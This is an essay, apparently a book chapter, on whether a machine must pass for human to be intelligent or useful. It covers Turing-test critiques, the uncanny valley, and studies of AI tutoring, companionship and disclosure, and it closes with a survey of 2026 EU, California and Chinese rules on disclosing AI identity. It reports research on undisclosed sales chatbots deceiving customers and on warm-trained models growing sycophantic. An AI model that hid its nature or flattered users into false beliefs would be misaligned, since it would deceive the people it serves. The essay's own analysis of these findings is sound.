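
The argument depends mostly on its premise about what intelligence is. Someone could reject that premise and define intelligence as thinking the way people do. An intelligent machine would then have to resemble people by definition, but the definition would settle very little. A program that proved a famous conjecture would count as unintelligent merely because its method was unlike a person's.

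A dog learns, remembers and solves small problems, but as Hayes and Ford point out, it would never win an imitation game. It would lose because it can't talk at all, so a defender could answer that only *human-level* intelligence requires passing for human. The dog is better evidence that the game can't measure degrees of intelligence. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) ranks spiders, sparrows, dogs, monkeys, eight-year-old children and adults in rising order of intelligence, and a judge looking for an adult human would reject all but the last.

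The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines Martians who behave just as people do, trade with us and write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work by quite different mechanisms. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent. But his Martians would pass the Turing test, so the example shows only that the inner workings can differ. French imagines a being that would fail, one exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience crawling, crowded corridors and long trousers differently, and enough questions would reveal these differences, but nobody would think it less intelligent because of them.

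The last case is a machine that adds 34957 to 70764 instantly and correctly. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. That is true, but disguise is a further skill that requires knowing how slowly people add and which mistakes they make, as well as being willing to pretend. Turing also noted that a man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but this doesn't mean that the man can't think.

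A defender of the requirement could weaken it, so that a machine must only be capable of passing as human. The couple's assistant refuses to pretend, but perhaps any machine with really general intelligence could learn to pass if it tried. Intelligent people can fail a similar test, though. A brilliant engineer from Brazil might practise for years and still not convince Finnish farmers that she grew up on the farm next door. Nor did the human witnesses show a lack of intelligence when they lost most of their games to GPT-4.5. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, observes that nobody uses the game to measure general intelligence in people, and agrees with French that it tests for cultural similarity.

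### Turing's concession

Turing himself raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called the objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can nevertheless play the imitation game satisfactorily.

The reply is that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence but not necessary. Turing never held that only something that can converse like a person is intelligent, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the common charge that the test is chauvinistic to be beside the point.

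The encyclopedia also treats success in the game as evidence that comes in degrees, so the asymmetry between passing and failing can be put into numbers. Suppose that 20% of intelligent machines would pass a certain test, that 1% of unintelligent ones would, and that a particular machine has a 50% chance of being intelligent before it takes the test. If it passes, the odds that it is intelligent become 0.20 to 0.01, or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. If it fails, the odds become 0.80 to 0.99, and the probability drops only to about 45%. In this case, passing is much stronger evidence than failing. But if the test were so short that 20% of unintelligent machines passed it too, a pass would leave the probability at 50%.

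Turing's reply removes the worry about a machine that passes his test, but it doesn't help us judge one that thinks well and fails. French points out that Turing therefore had to argue both that a machine that passed would be intelligent and that engineers could build one. If no machine could ever pass, the first claim might still be true, but it would matter much less.

### Aircraft and birds

Hayes and Ford object that the game rewards a machine for hiding what it does best. One winner of the Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford thought such tricks had no place at the centre of a science, and that a machine that won this way would be "an artificial con artist". They also predicted that a machine that combined AI's successful techniques would be "far too good and far too bad" to pass, superhuman in some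 ways and inept in others. This fairly describes GPT-6 Astra, which finishes a week's worth of software work but usually can't fit a round puzzle piece into its recess.

They compare the game with early attempts at flight. For centuries, inventors copied birds by making wings that flapped, and some attached a beak to the front. This was reasonable when nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when engineers set themselves functional goals. The Wright brothers worked on power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering one at a time, and used devices unlike anything on a bird, such as box kites and launch catapults. Modern aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, but they would fail a Turing test for flight that required them to be indistinguishable from birds, because they can't land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea.

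French tells the same story as a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers try to define flight. They reject moving through the air as a definition because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up because a balloon does that. They give up and agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. This test correctly rejects pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, which do fly.

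The comparison makes the conclusion vivid but supports it less than it seems to. We recognize the islanders' mistake because we already know what flight is and can see that a helicopter does it, but people don't agree on what intelligence is. Existing measures of generality can rank the same machine very differently, and Whitby concedes that AI still needs a definition that refers to neither humans nor machines. The history of aviation also gives no reason to accept the premise that intelligence is an ability to solve problems and learn.

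AI has also developed differently from how Hayes and Ford expected. They thought progress would come from general principles of cognition, and saw imitation of people as a dead end. But the most capable machines of 2026 began as networks trained to predict what people write, so imitation turned out to be a very good start. Reinforcement learning then took them beyond human performance in some fields. This history counts against Hayes and Ford's advice to engineers, but not against their claim that an intelligent machine need not resemble a person, since a machine can learn from human writing and end up with abilities that no person has.

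Finally, an aircraft that is in the air under control is plainly flying, but many people would wonder whether a machine that solved every problem put to it really understood anything. For them, the comparison with flight leaves out the main question, and Harnad's defence of the test begins with that question.

### French's argument from experience

French accepts that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he argues that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. His argument starts from what he calls the subcognitive level, the network of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime.

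1. How people answer many questions depends on these associations, which come from living in a human body and a human culture.
2. An interrogator can ask such questions, and can find out beforehand how people usually answer them.
3. A machine that hasn't lived a human life won't have the same associations, and nobody could program them all in.

In one version, the interrogator measures how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word. They recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after "dog". In another, she asks 50 to 100 questions about invented words, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is, from 0 to 10, as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French thinks "Flugblogs" sounds awful for a cereal because it calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", while "Flugly" is rather sweet because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". A third version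 uses ordinary words and asks how good a pile of dry leaves is as a hiding place, or a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. The interrogator compares both players' answers with the averages from her poll and picks the closer one as the human.

French thinks banning these questions wouldn't help, because no line separates them from other questions. Seeing that one thing can serve as another is part of making analogies, which any test of intelligence should include. He believes every intelligent being needs some network of this kind, though it need not be a human one. In a later paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he concludes that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a person could pass.

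The test is less reliable than he suggests. Turing separated the players from the interrogator to keep out irrelevant clues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the rules could exclude reaction times for the same reason. People also disagree about the ratings. One of its contributors finds "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear because it recalls a rude word from college.

French's scoring rule has a deeper flaw, because it favors the player whose ratings are closest to the average, and real people's ratings differ from the average. Suppose they typically differ by 2 points. The human player's squared distance from the average is then about 2² = 4 per question, while a machine that could estimate the averages to within 1 point would have a squared distance of at most 1. The interrogator would pick the machine as the human. She could instead look for answers that were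 suspiciously close to the average, but then she would need to know how people's ratings vary as well as their averages.

The argument therefore depends on whether a machine could estimate the averages without a body. Turney (2001) argued that it could, by extracting statistics from a very large collection of text. People's associations with things like dry leaves and teddy bears affect which words they use together when they write. Language models take the same idea much further.

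French (2012) partly accepted this. He thought that recordings of people's lives and the mass of text online might let a computer answer questions about feelings that it could not have answered ten years earlier. But he was still "convinced" that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because some questions would always depend on having a body. For example, if you put your palms together with the fingers spread, fold the two middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, and then try to part each of the other pairs of fingertips in turn, the ring fingers won't separate. A computer might find this fact online, since French's own article includes it, but he expected that there would be thousands more that nobody had written down.

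Jones and Bergen's results, first released in 2025, refute a simple version of French's prediction. GPT-4.5 had no bodily experience, such as falling off a bicycle, yet judges took it for the human more often than they took the actual human. But French had in mind a much harder, "no-holds-barred" test, and the judges in that experiment mostly made small talk. Nobody has shown that a machine could pass a day of questioning by an interrogator prepared with poll results and finger exercises. Zhao and colleagues found that simple statistics can separate GPT-5's answers from people's, even where human judges struggle, which gives French some support.

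The short tests do weaken French's reason for the prediction. He thought a machine had to live like a person to acquire humanlike associations, but text has turned out to contain many of them. If machines still fail the harder test, the cause may be a few bodily oddities that have nothing to do with intelligence, as French himself says of the ring fingers.

Intelligence would not require passing the test whether or not French is right. If he is right, the test excludes every intelligent being without a human past, which is a good reason not to require it. If he is wrong, some machines without a human past can pass, but others may be just as intelligent and fail. In the same 2012 article, he named discovering and proving publishable theorems as one of AI's next great challenges. Machines have now done this without needing to know details of the human body, such as those about ring fingers.

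### Whether passing would be enough

Turing, French and many others think that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. This is the converse of the claim that intelligence requires passing, and it could be false even if everything above is right. Block argues against it by imagining an unintelligent machine that could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply.

To design the machine, Block starts with all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite because typing speed and the alphabet are limited. A large team of clever programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

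1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that picks its replies from a stored list of conversations, which its programmers wrote by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would answer as sensibly as she would, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of in advance. Block compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play would look brilliant, but it wouldn't show that he was any good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour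 is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block rules out one kind of inner process, a bare search through stored replies, and leaves open how many others would suffice for intelligence. His view is therefore consistent with his rejection of chauvinism in the case of the Martians. He also holds that if programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine rather than to them.

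*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine in his example isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. If that is right, behaviour could still determine whether a machine is intelligent.

Others object that nobody could build so large a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. But Block is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and even a machine that is only logically possible would refute it. Someone who treats passing the test as evidence of intelligence, however, as in the example with the odds, can ignore machines that can't exist. The encyclopedia also warns that ruling out a giant table doesn't rule out every other way of faking intelligence.

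ELIZA is a real but weak example, since its handful of rules fooled some judges. Language models, by contrast, have weights that take up a tiny fraction of the space Block's table would need, so they can't have stored a reply to everything a judge might type and must generalise from what they learned. Block suspects that intelligence requires something like using abstract principles to learn and solve problems. On that view, GPT-4.5's wins don't settle whether it is intelligent, because five minutes of small talk rarely requires such principles. The proof that VP ≠ VNP is much better evidence of intelligence in a machine than any number of judges mistaking a chatbot for a teenager.

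Passing the Turing test also shows less about the breadth of a machine's abilities than some of the test's defenders suppose. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation draws on arithmetic, games, politics and much else, so a machine that was extremely good at the imitation game couldn't be bad at everything else. That is plausible for long tests with expert judges but much less so for short ones, and even a machine that converses superbly might be unable to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

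### The defenders' best case

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, gives the test its strongest defence by using it to address how anyone can know that anyone else has a mind. He isn't interested in fooling judges, and he dismisses talk of percentages as "numerology".

Harnad argues that we can't observe other people's thoughts, so we infer them from what people do. Someone with a lifelong pen pal would be sure that she had a mind without ever having seen her. If she turned out to be a machine, her letters would still be the same, and it would be arbitrary to demand more evidence than was enough before. He adds that this requires no definition of intelligence, because if nobody can tell the machine from a person, nobody has a basis for calling only the person intelligent.

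One weakness is that the reader's belief that the pen pal has a mind never rested on the letters alone. A reader who assumes that a pen pal is human also assumes that she has a body, a childhood and a brain like the reader's own. If the reader learns that the letters came from a network trained on billions of pages of human writing, those assumptions no longer hold, and the training offers another explanation of why the letters sound human. Harnad partly meets this objection. He thinks Searle's Chinese room defeats a test that uses only words, so he prefers T3, in which the machine must also do everything a person can do in the physical world. He grants that no test, including T3, could prove that a machine has a mind.

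His defence doesn't make resemblance to humans necessary either. He believes that every animal with nervous tissue has a mind, and that extraterrestrials and robots might have one too. In principle, each species could have its own series of tests, and a machine might be indistinguishable from a mouse. He uses humans as the standard because we are surest that they have minds, and we become less sure as we consider creatures less like us. He also separates having a mind from performing intelligently. He says that anything that can factor a quadratic equation has intelligence by a purely functional criterion, but that people who wonder about machines want to know whether they have minds. Total indistinguishability may be the best evidence we could have that a machine has a mind, but a machine doesn't need to be indistinguishable from a human to show that it can solve problems and learn.

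*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could *learn* enough to play the imitation game, and that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, asked in the title of a 1962 article how to make a computer *appear* intelligent. Gonçalves thinks later critics, including Hayes and Ford, attacked Weizenbaum's question as if it were Turing's.

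Gonçalves says that Turing's 1950 paper excludes machines built to deceive, and Turing's remarks about coaching and cheating in the education of the child machine are good evidence for this. But when he discussed arithmetic, Turing described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that deliberately makes mistakes. That is a trick, so the paper doesn't exclude such machines as firmly as Gonçalves says.

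GPT-4.5 is a borderline case under his rule. It learned English from text rather than from a script, which fits the idea of a learning machine. But its best results depended on a persona that Jones and Bergen chose after trying several prompts, which looks much like coaching. Gonçalves holds that machines can now pass the test, and he draws the scientific lesson that a machine can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules, which holds whether or not the persona was fair.

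Gonçalves also explains why Turing chose ordinary people as judges. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. People who can predict what a machine will do are less tempted to call it intelligent, so experts might explain away any success. This suggests another way to tie intelligence to human judges, which is to define it partly by how people respond. But people can regard a machine as intelligent without mistaking it for a person, as chess players do when a program beats them.

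On Gonçalves's account, Turing made conversation part of his test as a concession to critics. He had been content to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess is bound by rules and that real thinking shows in language. Turing answered with a game in which the machine had to talk like a person, because his critics said no machine could do that.

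## Whether usefulness requires being indistinguishable from a human

In 2012, French imagined a machine that begins by admitting it is a computer. It asks people not to question it about falling off a bicycle or having pins and needles in a foot. It would rather discuss romantic poetry, China's one-child policy or the financial crisis. "I can't pass a Turing Test, but so what?" it adds. French wanted researchers to stop trying to build machines that imitate people flawlessly and to build ones worth talking to.

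French's machine compares itself to priests, who advise couples about marriage without having married, drawing on a lifetime of talking to married people. The comparison is imperfect because an unmarried priest has still lived a human life, but it shows that people can benefit from advice even when they know the adviser lacks the experience. French also expected machines to find patterns that people had missed, such as links between diseases and behaviour.

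The case against requiring a useful machine to pass for human goes like this:

1. A machine is useful to the extent that it does work people want done.
2. Much of the most valuable work depends on abilities that people lack, such as adding up a year's receipts in a second.
3. A machine that has to pass for human must hide those abilities.

The requirement therefore makes a machine less useful, which was also part of Hayes and Ford's complaint about the imitation game.

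The premise about hiding is too strong, because a machine needs to hide its abilities only from people who are watching. The couple's assistant could add up the receipts in a second and wait before announcing the total. If it waited thirty seconds each time, like the player in Turing's example, and did 200 sums a day, its owners would lose 100 minutes a day. A client who gets one email a month would lose nothing from the disguise, but wouldn't get a better invoice from it either.

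Usefulness sometimes requires passing as human, because a few jobs depend on being mistaken for one. A machine that chats with suspected fraudsters for the police is useless once the suspects realise it is a machine, and so is a fraudster's own chatbot once the victim realises the same. But the couple have no work of this kind, and a machine can be useful for many other purposes without passing.

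### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to imitation because it may harm workers. *The Turing Trap* (2022) distinguishes automation, in which a machine does a task instead of a person, from augmentation, in which a machine enables a person to do something new. Both can make a society richer, but an employer who can buy a close substitute for a worker needs the worker less. Gonçalves quotes Brynjolfsson's warning that workers then "become increasingly dependent on those who control the technology". This dependence is a trap because people who have lost their economic and political power can't easily change it.

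Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is an unambitious goal. If machines had taken over every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines. He argues that researchers, businesses and governments favour automation too much, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

Gonçalves replies that the distinction between augmentation and automation is vague and has little empirical support. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented the worker who operated it and displaced several others. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, whose founder reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether its warehouse machines augment the workers or the other way around. He blames an economic system that concentrates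 the wealth from automation, and asks why people contest the automation of office work but often accept it in factories.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, illustrates the vagueness. The study followed 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom received an AI system that suggested replies. Workers with the system resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. This looks like augmentation, since a person still handles every customer, but it also means that about 87 workers can do the work of 100 (100/1.15 ≈ 87). Whether the other 13 keep their jobs depends on how many customers ask for help and what the company decides.

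Gonçalves is right that the same machine can both assist people and replace them, but the choice of design still matters. A tool that needs a skilled person to run it leaves that person some bargaining power, at least until a better tool arrives. Engineers who aim to replace people can still do harm, even if the economic system rewards it.

The Turing Trap is about machines replacing human workers, which they can do without resembling them. Accounting software has replaced a lot of clerical work without seeming human. If the couple's assistant put a junior bookkeeper out of work, giving it a robotic voice wouldn't bring the job back. Brynjolfsson's argument is therefore a reason to care which tasks a machine takes over, and only indirectly whether it seems human.

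### Human shape, human manner and being mistaken for a human

Some tasks seem to call for a humanlike machine, but "humanlike" can mean having a body built like a person's, speaking and behaving as people do, or making people believe that the machine is human.

| Purpose | Human shape | Human manner | Being mistaken for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using rooms and tools made for people | Helps, especially hands and reach | Not needed | Not needed |
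| Being easy to use | Not needed | Helps, especially ordinary language | Not needed |
| Teaching | Not needed for most subjects | Helps | Not needed |
| Companionship | Not always needed | Often helps | Can make the comfort more effective |
| Undercover police work online | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

The stairs, door handles and high shelves in houses are designed for human legs, hands and arms, so a robot with similar proportions can use them without anyone rebuilding the house. A humanlike body presumably also makes it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people, as Figure's robot does.

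These are good reasons for humanlike hands and arms. They are weaker reasons for legs, since the couple's assistant gets around their kitchen on wheels. They are no reason for a lifelike face, because a robot doesn't need one to open cupboards or climb stairs.

Ease of use depends more on how the machine interacts with people. The owners already know how to ask a colleague for something, so a machine that understands ordinary requests saves them from learning commands. Waiting while they think also helps, as does asking which Harris they mean if there are two. The machine doesn't have to copy human habits that get in the way, such as forgetting half of a long list.

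Students can learn well from a tutor they know is a machine, even though teaching seems to need a person more than bookkeeping does, because a good teacher encourages students and notices when they are lost. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with good human teaching in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students, who knew the tutor was a machine, studied one topic at home with it and another in class, where instructors had them work through problems in groups. Half took the topics the other way round, so that an easier topic couldn't favour either method. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time.

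The experiment covered only two lessons, and the developers had given the tutor worked solutions and detailed teaching instructions. It therefore provides little evidence about an ordinary chatbot or a whole year of school. But it is direct evidence that students can learn well from something they don't take for a person.

A companion robot doesn't always need to look human to be useful. PARO, a robot that looks like a furry seal, had modest benefits for people with dementia. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents of 28 care homes. Some homes used the working robot, some used the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued their usual care. Residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off one. In video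 recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care, although a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between the groups.

### The uncanny valley

Looking almost human can make a machine less welcome. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in a 1970 essay that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and start to seem eerie. In his account, people warm to them again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Mori called this dip in affection the uncanny valley. One of his examples was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold and limp when someone shakes it. He thought movement would make the effect stronger.

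Mori offered a hypothesis without measurements. Mathur and Reichling (2016) tested it in *Navigating a social world with robot partners* with pictures of 80 real robots' faces, which ranged from plainly mechanical to almost human. As the faces became more human, their likeability ratings rose, fell and rose again. The amount of money people entrusted to each robot in an investment game showed a similar dip.

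Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) combined 72 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is roughly

g = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average reactions to the two kinds of face or figure and s is the standard deviation. The average g was 1.01, which is large. If reactions follow a bell curve, about 84% of the reactions to the ordinary figures are more favourable than the average reaction to the uncanny ones.

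This is good evidence that nearly human figures can repel people, but weaker evidence for the exact curve Mori drew, because the studies used ten ways of creating the figures and 39 measures of how people felt about them. Reactions to a short look at a picture also can't show whether the couple would get used to an odd face after seeing it every day for six months.

Mori advised designers to aim for the peak before the uncanny valley, with a moderately humanlike machine that people find appealing. Someone who wants machines to pass as human could instead take the valley as a reason to pursue a perfect copy, which would be on the far side. Mori's example was spectacles, which can be attractive without looking like eyes. His advice suits the couple's assistant, which gains nothing from realistic skin and might frighten a client if the skin were slightly wrong. It applies less to writing, where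 judges already found GPT-4.5 more human than actual people.

### Trust and reliance

Humanlike behaviour doesn't reliably make people trust a machine more. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Díaz and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries hold open-ended conversations with an AI system. Making the system's behaviour more humanlike led users to attribute more human qualities to it, but didn't consistently increase their engagement or trust. Some design choices increased the trust people reported in Brazil but reduced it in Japan.

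Even where a human manner increases people's trust in a machine, the machine still has to be reliable. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly, then tested them on tasks including factual and medical questions. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained to be colder stayed about as accurate as before, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors.

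Better training might produce a model that is both warm and accurate, as many people are. Until then, the couple should be wary of an assistant that comforts them about a tax bill. A pleasant manner makes the assistant easier to work with, but it may also make them less likely to check its sums.

### What changes when people know

The best evidence that passing for human can be useful comes from sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less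 empathetic.

The deception helped the company, but whether it helped the customers depends on whether they needed what they bought, which a purchase rate doesn't measure. The calls also followed a tight script and took place before most people had talked with a capable chatbot, so the effect may be smaller today. A client who has hired the couple has more reason to stay on the line than a stranger receiving a sales call.

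Knowing that a reply came from an AI also changes how much comfort people get from it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

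The wording can't explain this result, since AI wrote the replies under both labels. People plausibly value sympathy partly because another person has spent time and attention on them. A machine that passes as human can make them believe this has happened when it hasn't. The result is therefore poor support for making companions that deceive, because it shows that people want something the deception doesn't provide.

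Disclosure seems to matter much less when people are reading an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

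Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes critics of labelling rules who make a similar point. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, argues that content can influence people even after they learn it came from AI. A label identifies who wrote a message, but readers still have to work out whether it is true. The same finding is encouraging for honest uses of AI, because it suggests that a sound explanation of a tax rule may be almost as persuasive when the assistant admits to being a machine.

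### Counterfeit people

Some writers go further and argue that machines shouldn't pass as people even where it would be useful. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, 2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared machines that pass as human to counterfeit money. A forged banknote harms more than the person who accepts it, because it makes everyone less willing to trust real ones. Similarly, if people can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, they may stop trusting strangers, and Dennett thought democracy depends on that trust.

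He wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with severe penalties for the companies and executives responsible. He also proposed that AI companies put a mark in everything their systems produce, similar to the hidden pattern on banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them. Phones and computers would detect the mark and warn the user.

The comparison with counterfeit money explains why one successful deception can harm people who were never deceived, but it is less helpful for enforcement. A banknote without the right features is suspect, whereas ordinary human writing carries no mark. A forger therefore only has to remove the mark from a machine's text or use a model that never adds one. Marks can identify the output of companies that cooperate, but their absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

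In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, raised a different worry, about "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. It would talk fluently, remember its past, have a personality and claim to have feelings. He thought developers could build it with methods that already existed or would mature within two or three years. He feared that many people would believe in its consciousness so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship.

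Dennett's remedy wouldn't solve Suleyman's problem, because a machine can state in every message that it is a machine and still persuade people that it suffers when they close the window. Suleyman therefore wants developers to leave out features that suggest an inner life, such as claims to feel shame or to want freedom, and keep those that make the machine useful. This is feasible for the couple's assistant, which needs to remember their clients but can do so without claiming to have missed anyone over the weekend.

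If he is wrong about consciousness and a future machine does have feelings, a developer who followed his proposal and trained it never to mention them would have removed some of the evidence. That is a reason to study machine consciousness separately, perhaps in models that the public doesn't use, but it doesn't justify building products that claim feelings in order to keep customers.

### The law in December 2026

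The European Union, California and China all now have rules against letting some machines pass as people.

| Place | Rule | What it covers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Applies since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems already on the market |
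| California | Existing bot law | Bots that mislead people about what they are in order to sell things, among other aims | In force |
| California | SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California | AB 1609 | Customer-service chatbots of large businesses | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California | SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Companion chatbots and children | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
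| China | Interim measures on humanlike AI services | Services that offer continuing emotional interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 |

China's rules concern companionship more than work, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and education. They came into force on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, not a real person, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display further reminders, including one for every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. The rules are closer to Suleyman's concern than to Dennett's because they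 restrict emotional attachment as well as deception.

California's companion law requires a notice only if "a reasonable person" would otherwise think the chatbot was human (ETO AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). The law defines a companion by what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. They also say the new law for children will require companies to switch off a chatbot's lasting memory of conversations by default. That protects children from attachment by removing an ability that makes an assistant useful to adults.

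AB 1609 will forbid businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to present a customer-service chatbot as human. They will also have to disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would be misled. If a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them with one within 15 minutes or, in some cases, book an appointment, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law takes effect in January, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). The couple's business is far too small for this law to apply, but the existing bot law already bans misleading people about a bot's identity to sell them something.

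The European rules are the broadest. Companies that build interactive AI systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. A recent amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left this duty in place (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Safer and more transparent AI*, 2026). Article 50(2), which requires hidden marks in generated text, images, audio and video, resembles Dennett's proposal. Makers of older systems had until 2 December to comply with it (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

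The disclosure duty has two exceptions. One covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives an undercover AI agent as an example. The law therefore allows for a job that can't be done without passing as human. The other covers cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. Visible mechanical parts make this more obvious, while a lifelike appearance or a natural voice makes it less so. The Commission would apply this exception only where almost no doubt remains, such as to a simple AI feature in a kitchen appliance but not to a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. Its guidelines aren't binding on the courts.

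If the couple lived in the European Union, the maker would have to design the assistant to tell a client on the phone that it is an AI. A visitor to the kitchen might not need to be told, because the assistant's wheels and arms might make that obvious. The Commission adds that an agent should also name the person it is acting for. "This is the assistant from the bookkeeper's" wouldn't be enough, because human assistants say that too. If the client asked who was speaking, the assistant would have to give the same answer it gave on Monday. An email that the assistant sent by itself would also need to disclose that it came from an AI, but one that an owner properly checked and sent would not, even if the assistant had drafted it.

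## How past forecasts fared

Since 1950, people have been predicting when machines like the couple's assistant would be built, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Scoring these forecasts requires checking what the forecasters wrote, because people misremember several famous ones.

### Turing's 70 per cent

Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore win, by being picked as the human, in at least 30% of games.

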